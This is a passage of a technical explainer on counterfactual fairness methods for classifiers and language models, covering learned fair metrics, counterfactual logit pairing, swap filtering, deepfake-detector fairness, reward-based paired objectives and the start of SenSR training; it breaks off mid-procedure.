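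A language model can make several consistent changes to free text at once. When Fryer and colleagues told one to "make this not about Muslims", it changed headscarves to yarmulkes and a Muslim woman to a Jewish man. The result reads naturally, but the person's gender changed along with their religion, so either could account for a difference in the classifier's scores.

The model generated up to 16 versions of each comment, and automatic checks picked one for the human raters. Of the versions picked, 29% still referred to Islam, and for comments about transgender people, 56% still mentioned transgender people. Among 200 comments whose chosen version failed, 105 had an acceptable version further down the ranking. Developers using this method should therefore look beyond the top-ranked version and have people check the final choice.

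The replacement also affects how much bias the pairs can reveal. Fryer and colleagues ran the good pairs through Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. Replacing Islamic terms with Christian ones lowered the toxicity score by 0.08 on average, while the language model's rewrites lowered it by 0.15. Fryer and colleagues suspect that the classifier treats all mentions of religion as somewhat toxic. If so, swapping one religion for another would hide that bias, and training on such swaps would not remove it.

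### Building a fair metric without a list of swaps

Sometimes nobody can list the swaps, because the sensitive information is spread over many features. A developer can instead estimate the sensitive directions and build a fair metric that gives them no weight. Training methods that search for worst-case counterparts use such a metric to limit the search.

A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose a model represents each word by two numbers, with the name Greg at (1, 2) and Jamal at (4, 6). The names ought to be interchangeable, so the difference between them, (3, 4), is a sensitive direction. Its length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8). Any other difference (a, b) has a part along u, and projecting that part out leaves the distance

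d = |0.8a − 0.6b|

Greg and Jamal are now at distance |2.4 − 2.4| = 0. A third word at (6, 2) differs from Greg by (5, 0). The ordinary distance is 5, but 3 units of it run along u, so the fair distance is 4. With more dimensions, the same operation is

d(x, y)² = (x − y)ᵀ(I − P)(x − y)

where I is the identity matrix and P projects onto all the sensitive directions. In the example P is uuᵀ.

Real data contain more than two names, and the differences between them point in different directions. Yurochkin and colleagues took about 11,000 baby names from New York City, each represented by 300 numbers, and treated them all as comparable. They used a singular value decomposition to find the 50 directions along which the names varied most, and took these as the sensitive directions. The method needs no information about the race or gender that a name suggests.

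If only some records include the sensitive attribute, a developer can instead train a simple model on them to predict it. For the census data, Yurochkin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict gender from the other features and used its weights as a sensitive direction. They added the gender and race columns as two more directions. The final classifier can be trained and used without the sensitive attribute.

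These two approaches can give different answers, as in this example, which is not from the paper. Suppose the averages of two groups differ by (3, 4) on two features. Within each group, the features are independent and normally distributed, with variances 1 and 4. The ideal logistic regression weights each feature by its average difference divided by its variance, which gives (3, 1). Projecting out that direction reduces the distance between the group averages from 5 to about 2.8, so much of a pure change of group would still count as a real difference under the metric. A developer who uses logistic regression this way should check whether a second model can still predict the attribute after the projection.

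The list of comparable inputs can also be too narrow. Yurochkin and colleagues trained a second sentiment classifier using the same 94 names they tested it on as the sensitive directions. The gap between typically white and typically African-American names fell to 0.11, down from 7.01 with ordinary training and 0.30 with the New York list. But the broader New York list worked better on a kind of bias that neither list covered. The gap between "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food" was 0.23 with the New York list and 1.11 with the 94 names.

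Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, analyse what happens when the supposedly comparable inputs also differ in ways that matter. Let r be the variance along the weakest sensitive direction divided by the largest variance from other causes. Their bound on the error of the estimated metric includes a bias term of 1/(r − 1). This term is 0.1 when r = 11 but rises to 1 when r = 2, and since 1 is the largest error possible, the bound then guarantees nothing. More data of the same kind does not reduce this term.

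With 1,200 baby names as the comparable group and 50 sensitive directions, the metric removed five of seven racist, sexist or ageist word associations. For example, the effect size for the association of white names with pleasant words fell from 1.36 to 0.33 and was no longer statistically significant. Flowers were still more strongly associated with pleasant words than insects were, as they should be, though the effect size fell from 1.58 to 1.27. One association of mathematics with men and the arts with women remained, perhaps because the list contained names but no words such as "he" and "she".

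### Learning the metric from human comparisons

When people cannot agree on a clean group of comparable inputs, Mukherjee and colleagues recommend asking about pairs instead. Each answer says whether two inputs are comparable, and their model assumes that the probability of a "yes" is

2/(1 + e^(d²))

where d is the unknown fair distance. The probability is 100% at distance zero, 54% when d² is 1 and 9% when d² is 3. The method looks for the metric that makes the observed answers most likely. It uses large groups less efficiently than the previous method, but tolerates more noise.

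For the census data, Mukherjee and colleagues used the records, rather than people's judgments, to decide which pairs were comparable. Two individuals counted as comparable if they had different genders and their incomes were on the same side of $50,000, and as incomparable if their incomes were on different sides. This is convenient, but it builds any unfairness in past pay into the metric.

For their questions about whether person i is more similar to j or to k, Olson and colleagues assume a Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, in which

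P(i is closer to j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(d²(i,k) − d²(i,j))))

If the squared distance is 1 to j and 3 to k, the expert chooses j with probability 88%. If the distances are equal, the expert is equally likely to choose either. The fair metric has the same form as before, with an unknown matrix K in place of I − P. Olson and colleagues assume that K has low rank, so only a few combinations of features affect the distance.

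Their algorithm looks for the K that makes the answers most likely. Gradient descent from an arbitrary starting point might not find that K quickly, because the loss is not convex. So the algorithm first roughly estimates all the pairwise distances from the answers and derives an initial K from them, then starts gradient descent from there. Olson and colleagues prove that the algorithm's estimate approaches the true metric as the numbers of people and training steps grow, if the assumptions hold.

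They tested it on two artificial datasets and three real ones, about employment, credit card default and diabetes. For each dataset, they drew a random true metric of rank 3 and simulated the experts' answers from it, so no human judged anyone's similarity. They then trained a classifier with SenSeI, using the estimated metric, and searched for nearby inputs on which it did worse. The average ratio of the loss after the search to the loss before it was between 0.996 and 1.007, whether the search used the estimated or the true metric. The ratios under the two metrics differed by 0.14% to 0.60%.

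The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can recover a metric from noisy answers that fit its assumptions, but they do not test whether real experts' answers fit those assumptions. The simulation used half of the roughly 1.69 million ordered triples possible in each artificial dataset of 120 people. The method would also have to work with far fewer questions to be practical with human experts.

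### Pairs that should not be equal

The methods so far aim at pairs that deserve equal treatment, but even a flawless swap can change the correct answer. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Internet users often use "gay" as an insult but rarely "straight", so the first sentence is more likely to be toxic. An example and an altered copy whose correct labels differ are called an asymmetric pair.

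Suppose the insult is in the training data with the label "toxic". The ordinary loss keeps the insult's score high, and the penalty pulls up the score of its harmless copy. If instead the harmless sentence is the original and the insult is the copy, the penalty pulls down the insult's score, and the classifier becomes worse at detecting insults to gay people. Adding the correct label for the copy does not resolve the conflict. If the two outputs must be equal, the best the model can do is give both sentences a 50% chance of being toxic, for a loss of 0.69 on each.

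Garg and colleagues reduce the risk by applying the penalty only to comments that human raters marked non-toxic. They reason that a comment may be toxic only because it attacks a vulnerable group through a stereotype. Swapping in another group would usually remove the attack, so most of the comment's counterparts should not get the same score. A non-toxic comment usually stays non-toxic whichever group it mentions. They trained classifiers with and without this restriction, partly to compare how well each detects toxicity.

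The rule is simple, but it provides no correction for toxic comments, so it would not directly address the missed hate speech against women that Wang and Song found. Garg and colleagues also caution that the size and direction of an asymmetry depend on the task and the culture of the people involved, so no list of permitted swaps will suit every case.

### Filtering out unlikely swaps

Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, use a sentence's context to decide which swaps to make. In their example, a hateful sentence tells Mexicans to go back to their countries. The sentence is still hate speech if "Hispanics" replaces "Mexicans", but with "women" it no longer makes sense as the same attack.

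They separate such cases automatically by using GPT-2, an early language model, to compute how likely each version of a sentence is. They try 77 group terms and keep a counterpart only if it is at least as likely as the original. A sentence that states a stereotype usually becomes less likely when the group is changed, so the method discards most of its counterparts. It uses the stereotypes GPT-2 learned from its training text to recognise stereotypes in other text.

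In 2.9% of posts from the social network Gab, the original term was the most likely of all. When three of the researchers saw 500 such posts with the term blanked out, they picked the right one from four options 74.9% of the time, against 25% by chance. This supports the idea that these posts are specific to one group. A second test was less convincing, as raters given two possible counterparts agreed with the filter's choice 63.1% of the time, against 50% by chance.

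Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues then trained hate-speech classifiers with an absolute logit gap as the penalty, varying how they chose the swaps. They used about 27,000 posts from Gab and 11,000 from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts the classifier finds with the share of posts it flags that are hateful, and the logit gap on simple template sentences in which the group should not matter.

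| Training | Gab: F1 | Gab: gap | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 73.3 | 1.99 | 78.5 | 1.16 |
| All swaps, non-hateful posts only | 70.0 | 1.98 | 77.6 | 0.98 |
| Swaps within one category, such as race | 62.1 | 2.24 | 80.3 | 1.06 |
| Random words in place of group terms | 66.5 | 1.24 | 80.6 | 0.99 |
| Swaps that pass the likelihood filter | 73.3 | 0.87 | 82.0 | 0.53 |

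The filter more than halved the gap on both datasets without lowering F1. Restricting the penalty to non-hateful posts, as Garg and colleagues propose, did little to narrow the gap and slightly reduced F1. Swapping only within a category lowered F1 by 11 points on Gab and widened the gap.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also count smaller gaps on stereotypical sentences as an improvement, which seems to conflict with their argument that equal outputs may be wrong for these sentences. The evidence for the filter is therefore stronger for pairs that should be equal than for asymmetric ones. Likelihood also depends on how common a word is, so the filter may accept a swap from a rare group term to a common one even when it changes the label, and reject the reverse swap even when it changes nothing important.

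### When similar inputs belong to opposite classes

Asymmetric pairs are the norm in deepfake detection. A face-swap program takes a real picture, called the target, and inserts facial features from a picture of someone else, the donor. The result still looks much like the target, but the detector has to label it fake and the target real.

Hou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Individual Fairness in Deepfake Detection*, measured the distances between pictures in 1,000 sets, each containing a fake, its real target and its real donor. On average, the fake was 42 from the target, while the donor was 114 from the target. After the pictures were converted to frequencies, which might be expected to expose traces of manipulation, the distances were 13 and 17, so the fake was still closer to the target than the donor was.

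A fair metric based on these distances would treat a fake and its target as more alike than two genuine photographs. The ordinary pairing penalty for such a metric is

max(0, |h(x) − h(y)| − τ‖x − y‖)

where h is the detector's score and τ sets how much the scores may differ per unit of distance. Hou and colleagues set τ to 0.00005 when they evaluate their detectors. At a distance of 42, the scores may then differ by only 0.002 before the penalty applies. They argue that this penalty forces fakes and their targets towards the same score and so erases the distinction that the detector has to learn.

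The remedy keeps the penalty but changes how it measures similarity. A program cuts each picture into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and shuffles them, which breaks up the face. It then subtracts a denoised version of the result, leaving mostly fine irregularities, and converts these to frequencies. In this form, a fake is farther from its target than the target is from the donor, so the metric fits the task.

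Hou and colleagues also give the detector a randomly chosen reference picture during training, together with the difference between it and the input. This is meant to help with unfamiliar kinds of fakes. They also use sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters at which the loss stays low when they shift slightly.

The next table gives the AUC on five collections of real and fake faces, with the same neural network throughout. The AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random real picture and a random fake in the right order.

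| Test collection | No penalty | Ordinary pairing penalty | Full remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 92.76% | 93.12% | 98.53% |
| DFDC | 92.39% | 91.45% | 96.89% |
| Celeb-DF | 97.00% | 97.20% | 99.15% |
| DFD | 92.94% | 93.84% | 96.23% |
| AI-Face | 99.77% | 98.98% | 99.20% |

The ordinary penalty did not erase the distinction between real and fake pictures. It changed the AUC by less than one point in either direction. The penalty weight was very small (λ = 0.001 for the full remedy), so the ordinary loss may have kept the two kinds of picture apart. The danger Hou and colleagues describe follows from the formula, but it does not appear in their results.

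The full remedy raised the AUC on four of the five collections and lowered it slightly on AI-Face. On FaceForensics++, it reduced the paper's new unfairness measure, which uses the altered pictures to judge similarity, from 1.25 to 0.47, while the ordinary penalty reduced it only to 1.11. When Hou and colleagues trained on FaceForensics++ and tested on other collections, the AUC rose from 58.8% to 62.1% on DFDC, from 62.7% to 76.6% on Celeb-DF and from 68.2% to 80.8% on DFD.

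It is less clear how much of this comes from the better metric. Removing any one of the remedy's five components still left an AUC of 97.9% to 98.1% on FaceForensics++, so no single component explains the gain of almost six points. Hou and colleagues also added only the penalty with the new similarity measure, without the reference pictures, to two existing detectors, UCF and PG-FDD. In UCF, the AUC rose by 0.17 points and the unfairness measure fell from 0.86 to 0.64. In PG-FDD, the AUC rose by 0.34 points and the unfairness measure fell from 0.61 to 0.47. This suggests that the new metric makes similar manipulations receive more similar scores, but that most of the improvement in detection probably comes from the other changes.

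## Training on prepared pairs

Once a developer has a list of permitted swaps, they can draw counterparts from it at random while the model trains. Because the method doesn't search for the most damaging swap, it takes little compute and is easy to add to an existing training program. The standard version is counterfactual logit pairing, from Garg and colleagues.

### One training step

1. The program draws a batch of labelled examples.
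2. It searches each example for listed group terms and replaces every one it finds with another listed term chosen at random. This altered copy is the counterpart.
3. The model computes a logit for every original and every counterpart, using the same parameters.
4. The program adds the ordinary loss on the originals to λ times the absolute logit gap of each pair.
5. It computes the gradient of this total and updates the parameters once.

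A comment that contains one of 35 listed terms has 34 possible counterparts. The penalty on one randomly chosen counterpart equals, on average, the mean penalty over all 34, but it is noisier. Garg and colleagues trained for five passes through the data, so the model saw at most five counterparts of any comment, though other comments supplied other combinations of terms.

Suppose λ is 1 and the batch contains "Some people are gay", whose counterpart is "Some people are straight". The model scores the original as 98% likely to be toxic, although its label is "not toxic". The ordinary loss pushes the original's logit down with a strength of 0.98, and the penalty adds another 1. The penalty also pushes the counterpart's logit up with a strength of 1, and the ordinary loss doesn't oppose this because the procedure computes it on originals only. The two scores move towards each other, and once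 they meet, the ordinary loss on the original pulls both down.

Training on a comment with a counterpart takes about twice as much computation as usual, since the model has to process two texts. A comment without a listed term has no counterpart and contributes only its ordinary loss. The finished model runs at its normal speed.

A ready-made version for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, handles comments without a listed term differently, by leaving them out of its separate dataset of pairs. *Counterfactual Logit Pairing* (Radharapu, 2023), which announced the software, points out that the pairs need no labels. The software repeats the pairs until there are as many of them as training examples, and each batch contains equal numbers of both. The total loss therefore uses three predictions per training example, one for the example itself, one for the original in the pair and one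 for its counterpart, which roughly triples the computation.

The repetition also makes the penalty stronger. If 5% of comments mention a group, the other 95% add zeros to the average penalty in Garg and colleagues' formula, whereas TensorFlow averages only over pairs. If both versions measure the gap the same way, TensorFlow's penalty is 20 times as large for the same λ, so a developer who switches between them has to tune λ again.

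Mistakes in making the pairs can go unnoticed. In TensorFlow's *Creating a custom Counterfactual Logit Pairing Dataset*, a function that should replace "man" with "woman" prints "I am a gay man" as both original and counterpart. Identical texts produce no gap between the model's outputs, so training on them would have no effect and raise no error. The function also searches for letters rather than whole words, and would turn "woman" into "wowoman". A developer should read a sample of the pairs before training.

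### Masking and augmentation

Garg and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. One is masking, which they call blindness. It replaces every listed term with the same placeholder during both training and use, so the model can detect that a comment mentions a group but not which one. Two comments that differ only in a listed term become identical, so the gap between their scores is exactly zero.

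A drawback of this guarantee is that masking also makes "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" identical, and a developer cannot soften the effect by lowering a λ. The guarantee does not cover counterparts that differ in several words, and the model may still infer the group from the rest of the comment and discriminate on that basis.

Augmentation treats the altered copies as ordinary training examples, so it needs no change to the training program. However, the objective has no term that compares the two versions of an example. If training on the copies doesn't remove the word's association with toxicity, there is no separate penalty to correct it.

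### The toxicity experiment

Garg and colleagues trained their models on 160,000 Wikipedia comments that human raters had marked as toxic or non-toxic. All the models were convolutional networks, which detect patterns in short runs of words. Garg and colleagues trained each kind of model ten times and averaged the results. They measured fairness on a private set of comments from another internet forum, where people mention groups more often.

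For each comment, they averaged the absolute difference in toxicity probability between the comment and each of its counterparts. They used only comments of at most ten words or word fragments, because swaps in short texts are more likely to make sense. They also tested sentences built from templates such as "NAME is a ADJECTIVE", in which the group named should never affect the toxicity. The table gives the average gaps.

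| Training | Non-toxic comments, 35 training terms | Non-toxic comments, held-out terms | Non-toxic templates, training terms | Toxic comments, training terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.180 | 0.241 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.226 | 0.155 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.082 | 0.165 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
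| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Penalty on non-toxic comments only, λ = 1 | 0.012 | 0.095 | 0.015 | 0.029 |

After ordinary training, changing the group term in a non-toxic comment moved its toxicity probability by 14 percentage points on average. The penalty reduced this to 0.7 points at λ = 1 and 0.2 points at λ = 5. Augmentation reduced it only to 12.7 points, and widened the gap on the non-toxic templates.

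*Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports similar trouble with templates. Models trained with counterfactual data became fairer on non-toxic text but less fair on toxic text. On short template phrases, they matched the original model for age terms and did worse in every other category.

Masking and the penalty both make the training terms nearly interchangeable, but masking associates them more strongly with toxicity. The masked model scored the placeholder by itself as 54% likely to be toxic, whereas single group terms averaged 12% in the penalty model with λ = 5. As a result, masking raised the toxicity score of "Some people are straight" from 2% to 61%, while the penalty raised it only to 14%.

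Garg and colleagues held back 12 single-word terms to test whether the models had learned to ignore group terms in general, and mostly they had not. At λ = 5, the gap on these terms fell from 0.091 to 0.076, a drop of about 16%, compared with 99% for the training terms. Masking hardly changed the gap. The gap was smaller at λ = 0.05 than at λ = 1, which suggests that some of these differences are noise, and the paper reports averages without a measure of spread. A developer should not count on the penalty to protect a group whose terms are missing from the list.

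### Fewer toxic comments caught

Overall performance looked unaffected. Every method had an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964, where AUC is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one.

The AUC can hide a change in a small part of the data, and it doesn't reflect where the threshold for removing a comment is set. At a threshold of 50%, the methods that narrowed the gap correctly classified more of the harmless comments that mention a group but fewer of the toxic ones. A possible explanation is that the penalty lowers the toxicity the model attaches to group terms, so abusive comments containing those terms also score lower.

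The losses were also uneven across groups. At λ = 5, the average difference between groups in the share of toxic comments caught widened from 0.082 to 0.112, while the difference in the share of non-toxic comments recognised narrowed from 0.084 to 0.041. At λ = 0.05, both differences narrowed, to 0.078 and 0.058, and the gap between counterparts on non-toxic comments still fell to half its original size. A small λ may be the better compromise for a moderation system that has to catch abuse of every group.

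Garg and colleagues then looked at individual decisions on toxic comments that mention a group. The model with λ = 5 misclassified 83 comments that the ordinary model had classified correctly, and correctly classified 20 that the ordinary model had misclassified. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83, and none of the 20, had a counterpart with a different correct label.

They conclude that asymmetric pairs account for a large part of the loss. That conclusion is reasonable, but the other 56 lost decisions outnumber the 20 gains by almost three to one. Better filtering of the pairs would probably not have prevented most of the losses. The count covers only toxic comments, so it leaves out the harmless comments that the model stopped flagging.

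Restricting the penalty to non-toxic comments did not protect asymmetric pairs as intended. Many toxic comments attack a specific group, so the gap on them should have stayed fairly large, but it fell from 0.241 to 0.029 at λ = 1, almost as far as with the unrestricted penalty.

The network represents each word by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the same embedding in every comment. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. It averaged 0.25 between pairs of group terms after ordinary training, compared with 0.87 under the full penalty and 0.81 under the restricted penalty, both at λ = 5. Training on harmless comments had made the group terms nearly interchangeable, so the model could no longer distinguish them in abusive comments either.

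Newer models adjust a word's representation to its context, which may make them better able to treat the two kinds of comment differently. The restriction also misses asymmetric pairs that start from a harmless comment. Garg and colleagues give the example of a non-toxic comment about "black power", which the swap turns into a comment about "white power".

### Pairing and augmentation on photographs

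Augmentation does better on images. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to make faces appear to be of the other sex by changing features such as facial hair and jawline. They trained one classifier to recognise blond hair in the CelebA collection and another to recognise smiles in the LFW collection. The table shows how often the edit changed each classifier's prediction.

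| Training | CelebA: changed answers | CelebA: accuracy | LFW: changed answers | LFW: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.26% | 95.53% | 18.06% | 90.85% |
| Augmentation | 4.65% | 95.41% | 12.15% | 90.34% |
| Pairing penalty | 2.53% | 94.10% | 9.20% | 89.77% |

Augmentation removed more than half of the changed answers on CelebA with almost no loss of accuracy. The penalty removed more but lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 1.4 points. The test sets contained only 230 and 144 edited photographs, so the difference between the penalty and augmentation is about five photographs on CelebA and four on LFW.

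The penalty also widened the largest gap between the sexes in how often the classifier gave a particular answer to images with the same correct label. This gap rose from 47.1 to 51.0 points on CelebA and from 7.7 to 8.7 on LFW. Jung and colleagues attribute the increase to features such as hair length, which correlate with sex in the photographs but which the edit is meant to leave unchanged. A model can ignore beards and jawlines and still rely on hair length. Jung and colleagues found that the model trained on pairs relied on such features more than an ordinarily trained model did, and they propose training the paired model to imitate the ordinary one in this respect.

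### A larger list of terms

For text, the weak results on held-out terms suggest using a longer list. Google's TensorFlow example is the natural starting point. It trains a toxicity classifier on Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments, and creates counterparts by deleting words for gender and sexual orientation instead of swapping them. The flip rate is the share of decisions that change when the identity term changes. After one pass through the data at λ = 1, it fell from about 13% to 1.3% for comments about women and from 14% to 1.4% for comments about men. The list omits slurs because deleting a slur should lower the toxicity score.

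Despite the method's name, this example penalizes the squared difference between probabilities, not logits, because the model's last step turns the logit into a probability. The penalty has little effect when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. A developer who copies the code but wants to penalize differences between logits has to change the model's output.

Klu and Sethi (2023), in *TIDE*, repeated the experiment with a lexicon of 15,123 terms for race, nationality, religion, gender and sexual orientation. The lexicon records whether a term can be pejorative and whether it has other meanings, as "black" does. They compared models trained on counterparts made in three ways: deleting the words on Google's list, deleting the terms their own tool found, and replacing those terms with very different ones from the same category. They tested all three models on the counterparts made with Google's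 list.

The next table shows each model's flip rate minus that of the original model, in percentage points. A positive number means decisions changed more often after paired training than before.

| Counterparts used in training | All comments | Black | Gay or lesbian | Gender identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete words on Google's list | +0.37 | +0.27 | −0.30 | +0.32 |
| Delete terms found with the lexicon | +0.08 | −0.09 | −0.74 | 0.00 |
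| Replace terms found with the lexicon | +0.34 | +0.36 | −0.30 | +0.26 |

Klu and Sethi conclude that the lexicon makes paired training more effective, and deletion with the lexicon beat deletion with the shorter list in every column. But by their definition of the measure, no version lowered the overall flip rate. Comments about gay and lesbian people were the only group for which all three versions lowered it. The result is far from the 90% reduction in Google's example, and Klu and Sethi do not explain the difference.

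Replacement did worse than deletion. Klu and Sethi suggest this is because a term has many possible replacements, but the software accepts only one counterpart per example. Deletion produces only one counterpart, so none is left out. In a separate experiment, they used augmentation with five counterparts per example, and the resulting model had the highest AUC on template sentences and the most equal AUC across groups. Using several counterparts per example may therefore matter as much as using a longer list of terms.

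### From class scores to written answers

A language model that answers questions does not produce a single score to compare. Comparing the wording of its answers is unreliable, because equally good answers can be worded very differently and a small change in wording can alter the advice that matters. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, compare answers by their rewards instead. A reward model, trained on people's choices between answers, scores each answer's quality. This score replaces the loss, except that higher is better.

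Developers already use reward models to make language models more helpful. In a common method called GRPO, the language model writes a group of answers (16 in this study) to each prompt. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. GRPO treats each prompt separately, so it never compares the answers given to a man with those given to a woman.

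The reward model can also add bias. Demir and colleagues scored identical answers under two prompts that differed only in race or gender. The white prompt received the higher reward in 69.0% of comparisons and the male prompt in 73.8%, by about 0.24 on average. A constant bonus like this does not affect training, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. But answers also scored higher under the prompt the language model had written them for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. This second bonus does affect training because it rewards answers tailored to a race or gender.

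Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of training prompts, of which 1,636 differ in race (black or white) and 946 in gender (female or male). One language model wrote the pairs, and another sorted them according to a policy drawn up with experts. In 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, the answers should be equivalent. In 379 asymmetric pairs, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers, the answers should differ. In the remaining 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, either approach is acceptable.

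### Four ways to compare two answers

Response Matching, the method most similar to logit pairing, penalises differences between the probabilities that the language model gives to each possible next word under the two prompts. This also penalises harmless differences, such as a changed pronoun.

Reward Symmetrization scores each answer twice, once under its own prompt and once under the other prompt with the group words swapped, and trains on the average. An answer that scores well under only one prompt therefore gets a lower reward than it would from that prompt alone. But the average does not penalise the gap between the two scores, so an answer with rewards of 10 and 2 still beats one with rewards of 5 and 5.

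Reward Expectation Matching penalises the gap between the average rewards for the two prompts, μ and μ′:

½(μ − μ′)²

The program adjusts the reward of each answer. Suppose the averages are 6 for the first prompt and 4 for the second, and λ (α in the paper) is 0.1. An answer to the first prompt that scores one point above the others in its group loses 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2, and an answer to the second prompt that does the same in its group gains 0.2. The penalty discourages good answers to the prompt that already gets better ones, which is a form of levelling down.

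The ordinary reward normally outweighs this. If the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 1, the same answer earns about 1 from GRPO, so its net reward is still about 0.8. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, training would favour worse answers only if the gap between the averages exceeded roughly 10.

The weakness of this objective is that rewards for different prompts have no common scale. The reward model learned only which of two answers to the same prompt is better, so a gap between μ and μ′ may have nothing to do with quality. Transformed Reward Expectation Matching solves this by comparing both sets of answers under the same prompt:

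½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

Here x and x′ are the two prompts, y and y′ are the answers to them, r is the reward and E is the average over answers. The function τ swaps the group words in an answer. For example, for the woman's prompt, the program takes the answers written for the man, changes "he" to "she", and checks whether they get as high an average reward as the answers written for the woman. Fixed rules decide whether "her" becomes "him" or "his", and leave phrases such as "Black Friday" unchanged. The rules don't change names, but they do swap group words that refer to other people in the answer.

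### What the language-model experiments found

Demir and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters. They first trained it on 10,000 prompts that did not refer to people. The resulting model treated groups alike but was not very helpful. They then trained it for 1,000 steps on the pairs that call for equivalent answers, once with GRPO alone and once with each of the four objectives. Each run took about 30 hours on three large graphics processors.

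GRPO alone made the model more helpful and less even-handed. Of the five versions, it ended with the largest gap between groups on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and the lowest accuracy on questions where equal treatment is correct. The four paired objectives reached a similar reward on prompts that mention no group, so they gave up little helpfulness. They slowed the growth of bias, but all four still left the model less even-handed than it was before GRPO.

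Three other language models rated the written answers for differences in advice, tone and assumed ability, and for needless comments about the group. Transformed Reward Expectation Matching scored highest. When a user asked how to help a grandmother choose a Medicare plan, the model trained with GRPO alone recommended "culturally competent" support if she was black and gave ordinary advice if she was white. The worse of its two answers scored 47 out of 100. With the transformed objective, the model gave general advice in both answers, and the lower score was 95.

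Response Matching did well on multiple-choice tests but poorly on written answers. The model's answers to two paired prompts typically began alike and then diverged. For example, it described a female change-management executive as a champion of gender inclusion, but described the ordinary job when asked about a male executive. Similar next-word probabilities do not prevent this, because a small difference early in an answer can lead to a different continuation.

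The judges' scores are rough evidence. Each judge saw only one answer from a pair and had to imagine how the model would have answered the other prompt. Agreement between judges, corrected for chance, was only 0.26 (1 would be perfect) on the pairs that call for equivalent answers. Averaging over many answers reduces the noise but not any bias that the judges share.

The penalty weight λ has to be tuned, as with a classifier. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 in the transformed objective further narrowed the gap on yes-or-no decisions, but lowered the reward, the judges' scores, and accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment.

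Demir and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn when the group matters. They trained on a mixture of prompts and applied the paired objective only to pairs that call for equivalent answers. This resembles Garg and colleagues' restriction to non-toxic comments, and it worked better. On pairs that call for different answers, the judges' scores stayed close to those of the starting model, whereas they fell with GRPO alone. But when the right answer to a multiple-choice question depended on the group, the model trained with the transformed objective was correct less often than the model trained with GRPO alone. The gap on yes-or-no decisions also ended as large as with GRPO alone, so the mixed training lost some of the benefit of training only on pairs that call for equivalent answers.

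## Training against worst-case counterparts

Random swaps can miss the alteration that a model handles worst. If a model handles 33 of a comment's 34 counterparts well and fails badly on the other, a program that draws one counterpart at random has a 3% chance of finding the failure on each pass. Random swaps also depend on a list of terms, so a comment without a listed term adds nothing to the penalty. Yurochkin and Sun did not apply logit pairing to census records because it was unclear what the counterparts should be. The alternative is to search each training example's permitted alterations for the one on which the current model does worst.

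The search needs a fair metric, a limit on how far the input can move under that metric, and a differentiable model. Ordinary training computes how the loss changes with small changes to the parameters. The search does the same for small changes to the input, then moves the input in the direction that increases the loss. This works for a neural network but not for a single decision tree, because a tree's output stays constant and then jumps as the input changes. Words can't change by small amounts, so for text the search alters the list of numbers that represents a word or sentence. The altered numbers may not correspond to any real text.

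### SenSR: the auditor's problem

In Yurochkin and colleagues' formulation of SenSR (sensitive subspace robustness), an imaginary auditor moves labelled examples to comparable places in the input space to raise the model's average loss as far as possible. Each move has a cost equal to its squared fair distance, and the average cost can be at most ε. Changing a label has infinite cost, so every example keeps its own. The altered dataset must therefore lie within a Wasserstein distance of ε from the original, where the Wasserstein distance is the lowest average cost of turning one dataset into the other.

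A model is "distributionally robustly fair" at levels ε and δ if the auditor cannot push the average loss above δ. For their results about training, Yurochkin and colleagues use a gap instead, which should be small:

fairness gap = highest average loss within the budget − average loss on the unmoved data

The budget limits the average squared distance, so the auditor can move some examples farther than others. With four examples and ε = 0.25, one example can move a squared distance of 1 if the others don't move. The measure also detects unfairness only in aggregate, as Yurochkin and colleagues acknowledge. If the auditor can raise only one person's loss in a dataset of 10,000 people, and raises it by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.0005.

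Searching over all possible altered datasets looks hopeless, but a duality theorem replaces the budget with a price. Let μ be a charge per unit of squared distance (the paper calls it λ). The highest average loss within the budget then equals

min over μ ≥ 0 of { με + average of max over x [ℓ(x, yᵢ) − μ d²(x, xᵢ)] }

where ℓ(x, yᵢ) is the loss at the altered input x with the original label yᵢ. Each example now has its own search, and the only thing the searches share is the charge μ. A high charge keeps the altered inputs close to the originals, and a low one lets them wander.

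One training step of SenSR works as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of labelled examples.
2. For each example, it searches for the input x* with the highest loss minus the charge for distance, ℓ(x, yᵢ) − μ d²(x, xᵢ).
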